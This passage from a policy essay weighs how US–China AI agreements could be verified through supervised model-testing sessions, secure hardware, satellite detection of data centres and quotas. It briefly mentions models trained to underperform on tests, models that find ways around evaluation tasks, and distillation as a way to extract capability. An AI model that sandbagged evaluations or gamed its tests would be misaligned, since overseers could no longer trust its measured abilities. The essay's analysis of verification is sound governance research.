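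The same experiment suggests that black-box access may not be the safest kind. The second model recovered more of the ability from worked solutions, which are ordinary written answers that any user can see, than from the probabilities for the next word. When the researchers trained it on those probabilities instead, it recovered only 12 per cent of the ability from a list of the most likely words and 57 per cent from the full set. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that questions and answers alone are enough to approximate a model.

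### Supervision, limits and secure hardware

An access session has a great advantage over an open commercial service because the host knows who is asking. Anthropic had to work out which of thousands of false accounts belonged to the same laboratory. In a supervised session, one team would ask a fixed number of questions on the host's computers.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that judging a defence requires first specifying how many questions an attacker may ask, how much data the attacker has, and what the system shows in reply. The paper describes such defences as early-stage. Negotiators could directly fix the number of questions and what the system shows. The host's computer could mark the answers and show the visitors only the scores, perhaps with a few full answers that the visitors choose afterwards. This would resemble the INF procedure for SS-25s,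 in which inspectors took readings from every canister and opened one.

Evaluators who see only scores and can't read the answers may not notice that the marking is wrong or that the model found a way around the task. A leak would do the most harm if it came from the most important tests, because a full answer to a question about pathogens or cyberattacks may be dangerous in itself.

Some commercial defences would make an inspection unreliable. The joint advisory recommends that companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. A host that did this to visiting evaluators would protect its model but also falsify the test. The agreement would have to forbid such changes during sessions, and the visitors would need a way to check, such as comparing the model's answers to a few ordinary questions with those it gives the public.

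Secure hardware could in principle protect both sides. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. The host would load its model, the visitors would load their questions, and neither would see the other's secrets. The second processor would sign the result, and would erase its keys if anyone opened the case.

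No such system was ready when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Commercial chips could already encrypt data during a computation, but not yet across several chips at once, which large models require. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would do this. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security. They also warned that a developer might train a model to do badly on tests. Detecting that while keeping the training private is very difficult, and a tamper-proof case would not solve the problem.

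A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the most useful ones for treaties were also the least mature. It cited an estimate that a way to measure compute on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to reach enough chips. Early sessions would therefore have to rely on supervision and limits on questions, which are available now.

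### What outsiders can see

Satellites backed up both treaties. They could show an SS-25 base when the garage roofs were open, and they let some Open Skies members check the images from the aircraft.

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on whether and how its developer has released it. If the weights are public, a rival government can download them and examine the whole model. If the model is available only as a service, the government can still send it prompts and study the answers. If the model is unreleased, the government has only company statements, leaks and whatever its spies can find. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which was not available to the general public.

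Large data centres, at least, are easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced more than three quarters of the chips (15.7 million) to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better.

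However, nobody can reliably spot a data centre by satellite if it is smaller than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Larger sites can be spotted mainly because of their cooling equipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover clusters of more than 16 H100s, so a site just too small for satellites to spot reliably could be some 600 times the treaty's threshold.

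A satellite also cannot show which model is inside a building. Electricity use shows that a site is busy, but large scientific simulations can look much like AI training. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against deceptive operators, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

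The INF Treaty also had blind spots, since inspectors could not enter unlisted buildings. But a new missile needs flight tests, and American intelligence used evidence from those tests to build its case against the 9M729. A developer, however, can test a model thoroughly inside the data centre where it was trained, where satellites cannot observe the tests.

The best approach is to use outside evidence to find large sites and inspectors to check what happens inside them. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that monitoring declared sites would still work if dangerous models came to need much less compute, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. The search for hidden sites would fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for declared sites that would record traffic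 between a data centre and the outside world so that both parties could check it later, though the device is so far only a schematic design.

### No zero to arrive at

The INF parties were unequal for only three years, until both had destroyed the missiles the treaty banned. But AI developers keep producing new models, and neither government plans to stop them.

The gap between the two countries can also change quickly, partly because of their own policies. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation. If they are right, better protection against distillation could widen the gap, and a slowdown by American companies could narrow it. A quota that seemed fair when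 it was agreed might therefore no longer seem fair within a year.

Open Skies shows that an exchange can last without an end point. Its members never agreed to reduce anything, yet the flights between Russia and the West went on for almost two decades. The combined rule would also adjust without renegotiation. If country B went from four new models a year to 12, the sessions it owed would rise from 10 to 18, as many as A owed. But test results would go out of date much faster than missile counts did, because a developer might replace the model within months.

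Growth also affects whether the leader wants an agreement. Daley has in mind a limited bargain in which each side warns the other of large training runs. This makes sense if both expect to continue and neither thinks a small lead will become permanent. If a lead could be decisive, the leading country would lose part of its advantage by giving warning. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. No quota can create that acceptance if one government believes it is about to win.

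### Private owners

The INF Treaty covered some private property. Contractors owned Hercules Plant Number 1 and the Maryland factory that spent months preparing for a single Soviet visit. But the government was their customer for these missiles, which were going out of production anyway. AI developers, by contrast, would be giving people from their strongest foreign competitors' country access to their main product.

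Events in 2026 suggest that a company or its government can block access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Then, on 12 June, the American government restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from everybody until the government relented. But the government would probably need a new law to compel a company to admit Chinese evaluators. Daley assumes that national law would bind the laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters.

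*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, gives reasons to think that private ownership of AI companies matters less than it seems. The US government already buys AI from these companies for military use and may become more closely involved with them. Rivals may also assume close links between the companies and the government that don't exist. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A Chinese government that sees the companies this way would want to inspect their models regardless of who owned them.

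That answers the doubt about whether company models belong in the agreement, but commercial secrecy remains a serious obstacle. Daley recalls that disputes over commercial confidentiality contributed to the failure of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing inspection system. Companies would want protection against commercial use of what evaluators learned, and perhaps payment for the time and computing power, whereas INF hosts had no such claims to settle.

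### Is arms control the wrong model?

Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". He thinks arms control can teach AI negotiators how to reason about inspection, but does not expect the same strategic conditions to hold. He worries most that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. As software gets better at detecting forbidden training runs, it also reveals more about other things from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The host then restricts the data, which leaves the other side less certain. Domestic opponents on that side use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host worry even more about spying.

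This is a real danger for continuous monitoring of data centres. It is smaller for an access session that ends with a signed list of scores, though a rival could combine the lists from several years. Daley's remedy is what he calls *filterability*, meaning that the host must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants joint tests before governments commit themselves. He cites the scientists who spent two decades preparing the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though AI would need a much faster schedule.

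Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. In the paper, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector's inventory would be the same in either case. They also expect that China would cheat while American law would hold the United States to its promises. They would rather use Western control of chips and chip-making equipment to hold China back. According to a note at the end, Claude largely wrote the section with the counting argument, based on a conversation with one author, and both authors edited it.

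The point about inventory is a strong objection to limits on how people use models, but a weaker one to access sessions, which would test only what a model can do. Dodge and Hochberg also say that neither computing time nor weights are open to inspection, yet their own policy depends on governments tracking chips and remote access to them. They admit that current export controls leak badly. But if officials can learn to trace chips well enough to deny them to China, some of the same methods could help verify an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg's prediction of cheating is harder to dismiss, because evaluators might catch a false entry in the register but would have little chance of finding a model that China had left out.

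Writing for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander have a more limited objection. They support the talks between Washington and Beijing but want them to remain an exchange of methods between experts, without trading concessions. They would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and quote an analyst who calls it "politically radioactive". They mean access to use the models, for instance to find weaknesses in Chinese software, not supervised tests. But if use is too controversial to discuss, supervised testing probably is too. They accept that firmer commitments might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

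People who favour verification have a partial answer to each of these positions. They can reply to Dodge and Hochberg that inspection exists for rivals who expect cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable as long as they reveal tampering, which is the standard international nuclear inspectors use. Patell and Guest, who write about reassurance more broadly, add that the United States would reassure China out of self-interest, because a war to stop American AI would do the United States great harm even if it won.

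The reply to MacCarthy and Schonander is that waiting for trust before starting work on verification tools could mean they arrive too late. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could still build verification into the supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this opportunity is shrinking while the hardware needs years of work. This is a good reason to fund research and joint tests now, which MacCarthy and Schonander could accept. It is a weaker reason to open models now, and their judgment of the politics looks right for the moment.

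### Which parts of the rule survive

The five differences damage different parts of the combined rule.

| Difference | What it damages | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no fixed boundaries | The number of automatic sessions, which depends on how each side counts | The equal quota, which is the same whatever the length of the list |
| Access can pass on capability | Equal access to full answers, internal information and weights | Supervised tests that report scores |
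| Outside evidence is weak | Confidence that the register is complete | Sessions on declared models, and checks on large data centres |
| AI programmes keep growing | Any plan to let inspections shrink over time, and the value of old results | Automatic sessions, which follow the number of new models |
| Companies own the models | The promise of quick access when a rival requests it | The formula itself, if national law binds the companies |

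The incomplete register is the most serious problem, because evaluators cannot test a model that is missing from it. Leakage is easier to manage, since negotiators can agree to start with few questions and reveal only scores. The equal quota carries over best, because two governments that could not agree on what counts as a model could still allow each other four supervised sessions a year on models they had both named.
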